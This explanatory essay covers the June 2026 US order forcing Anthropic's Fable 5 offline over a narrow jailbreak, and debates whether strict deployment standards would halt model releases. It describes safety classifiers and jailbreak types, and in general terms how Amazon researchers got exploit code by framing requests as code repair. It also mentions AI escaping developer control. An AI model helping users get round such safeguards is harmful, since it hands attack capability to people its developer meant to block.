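# Would strict access rules halt new AI model releases? Deployment standards and the evidence on delay

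## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the claim it prompted

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a San Francisco firm whose models are called Claude. Deploying a model means letting people outside the company use it, through a chat website or through an API, a software interface that lets other programs send requests to the model and receive its responses. These companies' leading models run in data centres and users do not hold copies, so the developer can switch a model off for everyone within hours.

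On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models that it had released three days before. The US Commerce Department had just ordered it to bar foreign nationals from accessing them, after officials learned of a way around one model's safeguards. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. Anthropic replied publicly that if the government held every developer to the same standard, new models would essentially stop coming out. Whether that is right depends on what the standard was, which the government never stated publicly.

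### One model, two releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the predecessor of the two models. It could find unknown vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and combine several into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the general public. The company first gave it to 12 US technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more, so that they could patch their own software before hackers found the flaws (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Anthropic named this programme Project Glasswing.

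On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next-generation model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has heavier safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, with 53.3% against 45.7% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

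Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post published after the dispute ended, describes the safeguards most fully. The model is trained to decline dangerous requests, and Anthropic analyzes past use for signs of abuse. The company puts particular weight on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look like harmful hacking tasks. Classifiers make mistakes in both directions, so Anthropic set them to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably innocent. The company calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

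A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of blocked behaviours. Some narrow jailbreaks only unlock requests within the safety margin, which were probably innocent, while others unlock something dangerous. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that it expected people to find some for Fable 5.

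### From Amazon's test to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first firms in Project Glasswing. In the days after the launch, its researchers tested Fable 5, found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government on Thursday 11 June. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy was on a call with White House officials about something else when they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat it could pose to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other companies'. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays a slightly different account from Politico, in which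 Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

On the Friday, senior officials met and then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models down. Amodei replied that they had misunderstood the finding, which was not a jailbreak that frees a user from all of Anthropic's restrictions. The two sides disagree about how these hours went. A White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of begging the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said that there was no begging, or even asking, only a 90-minute deadline "with no details on the actual threat". *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump,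 alleged on X that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported on it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which The Straits Times published. Anthropic immediately needed a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

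The order did not bar Americans from using the models. They lost access because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as sending it abroad, which is called a "deemed export". In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technologies from this rule because of how it would affect business in the United States. Lutnick's order had no such exemption, so it covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company turned both models off for everyone by 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

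Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The first concession came on 26 June and applied only to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. In a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it. Trusted partners were organisations that the government had approved by name, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Although Mythos 5 was the less guarded model, restricting it to a short list of known users was itself a safeguard, whereas Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of potential users whom nobody had vetted.

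Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among the other Glasswing partners.

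### The government's reasons and its legal footing

Commerce sent its letter privately and declined to comment on it. Public knowledge of the government's reasons comes from reporters who saw the letter, Sacks's post and mostly anonymous officials.

Reuters, which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). That warning is more a legal ground for the restrictions than an explanation of them. Bloomberg's reporters found nothing in the letter on why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the concern.

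Lawyers at Mayer Brown examined the order's legal basis in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce notifies a specific company that it needs a licence for specific exports. He cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence where goods or technology might end up with a hostile country's military intelligence.

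The lawyers found both applications new. If the controlled item is the model itself, rather than its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or its source code, Commerce had never before claimed authority over that kind of item. Commerce had also told industry, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it. The lawyers accepted that the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they knew of no precedent for addressing it with a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

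Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. But the order worked while it lasted, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually reach other laboratories.

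An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had reviewed Amazon's jailbreak findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), which saw sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability. Officials had other grievances. One source told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos; Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* relays an Axios report in which other officials said the company had released the model without waiting for the review process under an executive order of 2 June. A person close to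 Anthropic, however, told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was urging emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before the jailbreak. By this account, trust had suffered when Anthropic added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, to an agreed list of 111 that would get Mythos. If that is right, Amazon's finding prompted the order but may not have been its only cause, and it would be a mistake to treat the order as simply the result of Fable 5 failing a technical test.

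### What the jailbreak unlocked

Anthropic described Amazon's finding twice, and the second description was less favorable to the company. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It said other public models could find them without a bypass. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

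Anthropic's post of 30 June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. The company also no longer called the vulnerabilities minor or previously known. Exploit code matters because it takes an attacker a step further than knowing that a flaw exists. Anthropic said every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, and it maintained that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. That may well be so, but the first statement, which contained the prediction about the industry, gave a milder picture of what Amazon had found.

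Amazon's report was not public during the dispute. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had worked with open-source code whose flaws were already publicly known and with new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account, the models helped repair the code, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. A script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, so the test scripts she described and the exploit demonstration Anthropic described could be the same material.

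Moussouris's account is the best outside evidence on the report, but it has limits. Anthropic chose her and gave her the document, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed it at first, and the number later passed 100. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They were drawing on their experience with such models in general, and Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the report.

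Several other points rest only on Anthropic's account. The company says that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did reach that view, it disagreed with another part of Commerce, which had restricted the model because it considered the safeguards weak. CAISI's view became public only through Anthropic's post. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of models, so outsiders may never see the test results.

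The same newsletter includes a point in the government's favor that does not rely on any unpublished document. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without its safeguards. The safety of Fable 5 therefore depended on those safeguards working, and an official who heard that they had failed in some respect had reason to ask how extensive the failure was.

### What Anthropic claimed

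In its 12 June statement, Anthropic objected that "a narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If officials held every frontier developer to "this standard", the company went on, "we believe it would essentially halt all new model deployments".

The claim concerns one particular rule rather than strict rules in general. Under that rule, the government recalls a model because someone has found a narrow jailbreak, or even a potential one. Anthropic presented the claim as a judgement ("We believe") and attached no estimate or study. It based the claim on its earlier statement in the same text that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. In the next paragraph, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded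 in technical facts. Anthropic also reasoned from the recall of an existing model to the release of new ones, which makes sense if developers will not launch models they expect to lose within the week.

It is also unclear what "this standard" refers to. A deployment standard is a test that a model and its safeguards must pass to enter or stay in public use. As far as reporters have described it, Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement and explained how to apply, and set no test that a model could pass or fail. Anthropic inferred the standard from what officials had told it, but other inferences are possible. According to one account in Herrera and Nolan, officials told the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, while in another they insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

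If no developer can build guardrails that nobody can bypass, demanding them would halt all new frontier model releases for as long as the rule stands. A demand to repair each jailbreak that comes to light would instead delay releases, by an amount that depends on how long repairs take and how often new jailbreaks turn up.

The order delayed Fable 5 rather than halting it. Commerce let the model return after one repair, on the same day that Anthropic publicly said it expected people to find more jailbreaks, some of them harmful. So whatever officials asked for on 12 June, they did not end up requiring perfect resistance. This is only one case, however, and Commerce has not promised to treat the next finding the same way. Repeated delays could also have nearly the same effect as a halt. Researchers find new jailbreaks every few weeks, so a developer that lost 19 days to each narrow one would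 spend much of a model's commercial life waiting for permission to sell it.

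## The case that strict rules would stop new releases

Anthropic's prediction is most convincing when read literally. Anthropic did not set out its reasoning formally, but its statement of 12 June supports an argument in four steps:

1. The government withdraws a model from public use once someone has demonstrated a narrow jailbreak.
2. Every frontier model has narrow jailbreaks.
3. No developer can find and remove all of them, now or soon.
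4. So under this rule no developer could release a frontier model and keep it on the market.

The conclusion follows if somebody also finds a jailbreak and shows it to officials, which is almost certain to happen. Officials heard about Amazon's technique two days after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to send it cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and has promised to notify the government of significant ones. Under the rule, each such report could be grounds for a recall, so developers and testers would have good reason to stop looking for jailbreaks.

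Outside analysts accept the premise that every model has jailbreaks. *Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, argued that jailbreaks are always possible because AI models are probabilistic, and that a model's availability now depends on who knows how to get around its controls.

Read literally, the rule would also treat cautious developers worse than careless ones, because a jailbreak can only unlock what a developer has blocked, and cautious developers block more. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique only got into Fable 5's safety margin, and other public models did the same work without a bypass. A developer could therefore reduce its exposure to the rule by removing safeguards, which officials presumably don't want.

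### Objections and replies

The government may have been applying a different rule. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Such a rule depends on what a model can do and how exposed its likely targets are, so it would apply only to models with the most dangerous hacking abilities, and only until those targets were better protected.

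Limiting the rule to dangerous models may not help frontier developers much, because dangerous abilities first appear in their new flagship models. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a new model that was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark, and OpenAI was already holding it back at the government's request. If each generation of models can find flaws that the last one missed, officials could ask for a few weeks of hardening every time, which would delay releases repeatedly but not halt them.

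The order is also hard to read as a rule about dangerous abilities because Anthropic found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. The jailbreak itself had not unlocked much, so if officials were worried about dangerous abilities, they must have been worried about what it implied for the rest of the safeguards. That worry is reasonable, but any narrow jailbreak of a highly capable model could raise it, so for those models the rule is close to the one Anthropic described.

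Another objection is that one order against one company is not a standard. Anthropic's prediction is conditional, so this objection doesn't refute it, but it affects how likely the predicted halt is. Transformer called the decision arbitrary, with no formal test or agreed threshold, and said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic. If the cause was Anthropic's conduct, as the official cited by Lawrence claimed, a more accommodating developer might face little risk of a similar order over a narrow jailbreak.

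Companies still have to treat an unexplained decision as a possible precedent. Forrester told its clients that general availability of frontier models is now conditional, and that the recall made the 2 June executive order's voluntary framework seem mandatory. The GPT-5.6 preview suggests that the government's influence over releases has spread beyond Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the no-jailbreak rule has spread, because the reported reason for the government's request was general concern about security.

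The argument might also fail for a developer that limits what a model can do instead of guarding it, so that a jailbreak unlocks nothing dangerous. Some of Fable 5's restrictions resemble such limits. Anthropic restricted the model's help with AI research, and Fortune (2026) quoted one critic who said that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the older, weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is still a safeguard, because the stronger model keeps its abilities and a user who fools the classifier can reach them.

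Removing the hacking ability itself would be harder, because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Forrester, following Katie Moussouris's account, reported that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but helped when the researchers asked it to fix the code. A model that cannot recognise a flaw will struggle to repair it. A developer could comply by selling a model that is worse at programming, or by improving the model only in areas such as law or medicine. Releases would then continue, but customers would not get the best programming model the developer had built.

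### Approval, uncertainty and cost

A rule that developers can satisfy can still keep models from the public. OpenAI raised this objection when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview, for which it had shared the names of the first customers with the government. It wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The complaint was about who may use a finished model and who decides, and OpenAI did not predict that releases would stop. It accepted the preview because it thought this was the best route to a general release within weeks.

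*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback on them. It quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the United States had had informal licensing without consistent rules since Mythos. Critics fear that without published criteria or an appeal process, officials could keep a company out of the market and leave it no legal recourse.

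Unclear rules can deter releases even without a ban. Developers have to weigh the risk of a recall they cannot predict, and their customers have to decide whether to build on a product that may be withdrawn suddenly. Forrester advised companies to test fallback models in advance and to list every workflow that depends on a single model. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic complained that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, which leaves governments with no agreed standard for when to act.

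This argument supports clear rules at least as much as lenient ones. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) used it against opponents of government review. They argued that without a settled process, large companies may hesitate to adopt new models, and the government will improvise something harsher after a serious AI-enabled attack. But clarity would not help developers if the rule were impossible to meet. For example, a clear ban on every model with a known jailbreak would still stop releases.

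Another argument is that licensing favours large firms, partly because compliance is expensive. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. Few start-ups could do either, so they would struggle to meet a standard based on what the leading developers do. Officials could also use their discretion to favour large firms. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported a voluntary review, conceded that letting officials help select trusted partners gives those officials a way to favour some firms over others, especially when the benchmark behind the process is classified. However, the developers that officials held back in June 2026 were two of the largest.

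### The draft order of 21 May

In the weeks before it forced Fable 5 offline, the administration had resisted anything that looked like licensing. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that set out a voluntary process. A developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set by the NSA, and then give the government access for up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein, working from a leaked copy, pointed out that the draft also included a clause stating that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

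Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker". According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening, and one source said that Trump "just hates regulation". However, OpenAI reportedly supported the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

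Sacks had by then left his post as White House AI czar but still advised the president. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the week he had indicated he would not oppose voluntary testing. According to a Politico story cited by Fortune, he later told Trump that the system would be de facto licensing and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Accounts of his part in the decision rely mostly on unnamed sources.

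On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order that cut the 90 days to 30. A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks had secured the shorter period. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing, although that clause was already in the leaked May draft. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. In the same briefing, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document.

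Sacks was pleased with the result. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) quotes him saying that laboratories could now take part without delaying new models. On that view, the main problem had been the length of the review, and a short enough review would cause little delay. But this depends on the reviewers keeping up. Frazier and Rozenshtein questioned whether CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the staff and resources to keep up even with 90 days, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers released six models.

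Sacks still opposed compulsory approval. On 8 June he warned on television that an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make the United States lose the race with China. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he puts the American lead at six to nine months. If that is right, a 90-day hold would last a third to a half as long as that lead. But a hold on public release doesn't have to slow research, because a developer can keep training its next model and use the current one internally while officials test it. The hold would delay customers' benefits and the company's revenue, and it could slow later development if the company needed that money.

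Four days after that interview, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic. The clause against licensing did not prevent this, because it limited only what that section of the executive order authorised, and Commerce relied on export-control law. Opponents of the May draft were right that compulsory control could follow soon after a voluntary scheme. But the control did not result from the scheme, and Commerce would have had the same legal powers without it.

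### The predictions about SB 1047

Developers and investors had made similar predictions two years earlier about SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as biological attacks, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer could not make such a model publicly available if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

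Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, gave the most direct warning about California's SB 1047. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". OpenAI (2024) quoted her in its letter against the bill two weeks later, and added that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave the state. NVCA, the venture capital industry's trade body, also warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill could stifle innovation.

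Some opponents made arguments similar to Anthropic's later one that nobody could meet the standard. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group of AI developers and users, objected to "technically infeasible requirements". Lofgren pointed out that standardised tests for critical harms did not yet exist, so developers would be liable under guidance that nobody had written. She also expected developers to stop releasing open-source models, because they could be held responsible for what other people did with the models. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

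The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) focused on the bill's vagueness and cost. The bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, but clarified only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Company officers would have had to describe the risks under penalty of perjury. The firm argued that this would frighten developers, and that start-ups would suffer most because they lack the legal departments of large technology companies. The firm had a financial interest in the outcome, having invested in nearly 100 AI companies.

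Supporters replied that the opponents were attacking a stricter bill than the real one. Lovely wrote in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz had falsely claimed the bill would make developers prove their models could not possibly be used for the hazardous purposes it listed. Legislators later weakened "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Wiener said that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). As in the dispute over Fable 5, the central question is whether the standard requires perfection or only reasonable care, which a developer with imperfect safeguards can meet. Andreessen Horowitz still had a point about vagueness, because a developer may not know before launch what will be judged reasonable.

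As evidence, Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple, but the article it linked to that claim attributed Apple's delay to the EU's "big tech law", which is about competition rather than the safety of AI models. These cases show that companies will sometimes skip a market, but not that a company would stop releasing models if it had nowhere else to sell them. Anthropic was closer to that position when the US government restricted both its exports and its domestic sales.

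Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody could test the predictions. A year later California passed SB 53, which, according to a California Assembly analysis, lacks the earlier bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers publish a safety framework, and developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter reporting duties, as a later Assembly analysis explains. These lighter duties partly address the complaint about start-ups.

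After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, San Francisco's developers kept releasing frontier models, including Fable 5. This is some evidence against the broader warnings that state regulation of frontier AI would drive companies out of California or make them withhold their models there. It does not show how a power to block releases would affect developers, because legislators had left out the provision that most directly threatened releases. A developer can comply with a disclosure law while selling a model with known jailbreaks. Under a law like SB 1047, it might have had to persuade a court that the remaining risk was reasonable, which no American developer has yet had to do.

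## The case for holding models back until they pass

Supporters of release controls make two arguments that people often confuse. The first is that someone outside the company can review a model before release with little downside except delay. The second is that if no model can pass a reasonable test, developers should not release any. Anthropic's prediction that releases would "essentially halt" counts against the first argument, which assumes that models can pass. It weakens the second much less, because people who hold that view would regard a halt as a sign that the test was working as intended.

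### Reviewing a model before release

US officials reasoned in the first way when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* relies on an unnamed source, who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The administration wanted to be sure that the company's safeguards were adequate for models that powerful. The same source said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6. The executive order of 2 June required no such approval. Still, officials were not trying to keep the model off the market, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

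Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce had acted against Fable 5 when customers were already using it. A week of review should do less harm before release than after it, because customers haven't yet built their work around the model.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an academic case for acting early. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is difficult to stop once a model is in use, and abilities spread quickly when others copy, steal or download a model. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to regulators, and a way to enforce the standards, which could include licences. Under the standards, developers would assess a model's dangerous abilities before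 deployment and let outside experts examine it.

The third reason is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. It is weaker for a model like Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off within hours. But a recall doesn't undo an attack already carried out, and the developer has to learn of the problem first.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the best-known model for such a system in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and the government grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results. They thought simply copying the FDA would suit frontier AI badly. The product that the regulator approves is hard to define. The harms are deeply uncertain,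 so a regulator may not know what to test for. Risks can also spread from one system to others, and many companies take part in building and using a model. But Carpenter and Ezell expected better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to solve some of these problems.

Fable 5 shows that the first doubt is a practical one. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the model, the safeguards or the combination, and whether each new classifier needed another review. If every change needed one, a developer might be slower to fix a jailbreak.

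The comparison with medicines also makes "only time" sound less reassuring. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system. A developer that waited that long would be selling a model several generations out of date. Nobody in the American debate has proposed a review nearly that long, but the burden of a review depends on how long it takes, which depends on who does it.

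The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding an independent assessor to the executive order's voluntary review of up to 30 days. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from the research centres it already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal acknowledges that another reviewer takes time and resources, but calls this manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This is a plausible reason to expect a short delay, but the proposal does not measure the delay or give a number of days.

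The Federation of American Scientists is mainly concerned about who decides. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and rules on whether a particular model meets it. The Federation objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It prefers the defence research centres partly because their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

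The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI, raises a similar problem. It is a likely home for any future approval system, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has led to concerns about its independence. A reviewer that answers to the White House could block or pass a model for political reasons, and faster review wouldn't prevent that.

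A review must also be able to block a release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and that outside testing is now a minimum. He supports requiring both but doubts that either will have "teeth", and he expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without taking the exercise seriously. If he is right, a testing requirement might delay releases but never block one.

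### If no model can pass

The second argument is about the burden of proof. To recall an ordinary product, a regulator usually has to show that it is dangerous, but under approval regulation the maker has to show that a product is safe enough before it can be sold. This requirement applies even if every manufacturer fails to meet it. If no company could build an airliner that met the safety standard, few people would conclude that airlines should fly airliners that didn't meet it.

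Some people apply this reasoning to the development of AI as well as its release. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. They count human extinction among those risks. Under such an agreement, if a developer could not show that its next system was safe, that would be a reason to wait, however long it took.

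Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project are more sceptical about tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports their argument that judging models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They worry that companies would continue dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". They therefore object to the first argument because a dangerous model could pass the test, which is the opposite of Anthropic's fear that no model could.

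The usual reply is that these arguments count the harm a model might do but ignore the benefits people miss while it is unavailable. OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made this point in an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, where they said that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". They expected enormous benefits from it and thought that preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause for similar reasons. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely.

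These reasons support different conclusions. If the problem with a pause is that rivals would continue, an agreement that included them would solve it, and thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would then want a pause. If the problem is the lost benefits, even a worldwide pause would have that problem. Scher and colleagues try to reduce the loss by keeping today's safe applications available, so people would lose only what the next models would have added. That loss could still be large, for instance if the next model would have found a treatment or a serious software flaw.

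The strength of the burden-of-proof argument depends on the harm. It is strongest for an irreversible catastrophe, because a mistake might destroy benefits that waiting would only postpone. It is much weaker for a jailbreak that gives users what other public models already provide, because withholding the model prevents little harm. The argument's most forceful proponents are mainly worried about losing control of superhuman systems, and their reasoning does not show that the government was right to withdraw Fable 5 over Amazon's finding.

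Public release can be too late to apply the test. If a system might escape its developer's control, the danger begins while the company is training it or using it internally. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the hard questions are whether particular restraints are feasible and desirable. It is relatively optimistic about domestic regulation, but "still fairly pessimistic" overall.

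### How Anthropic could support blocking and oppose the order

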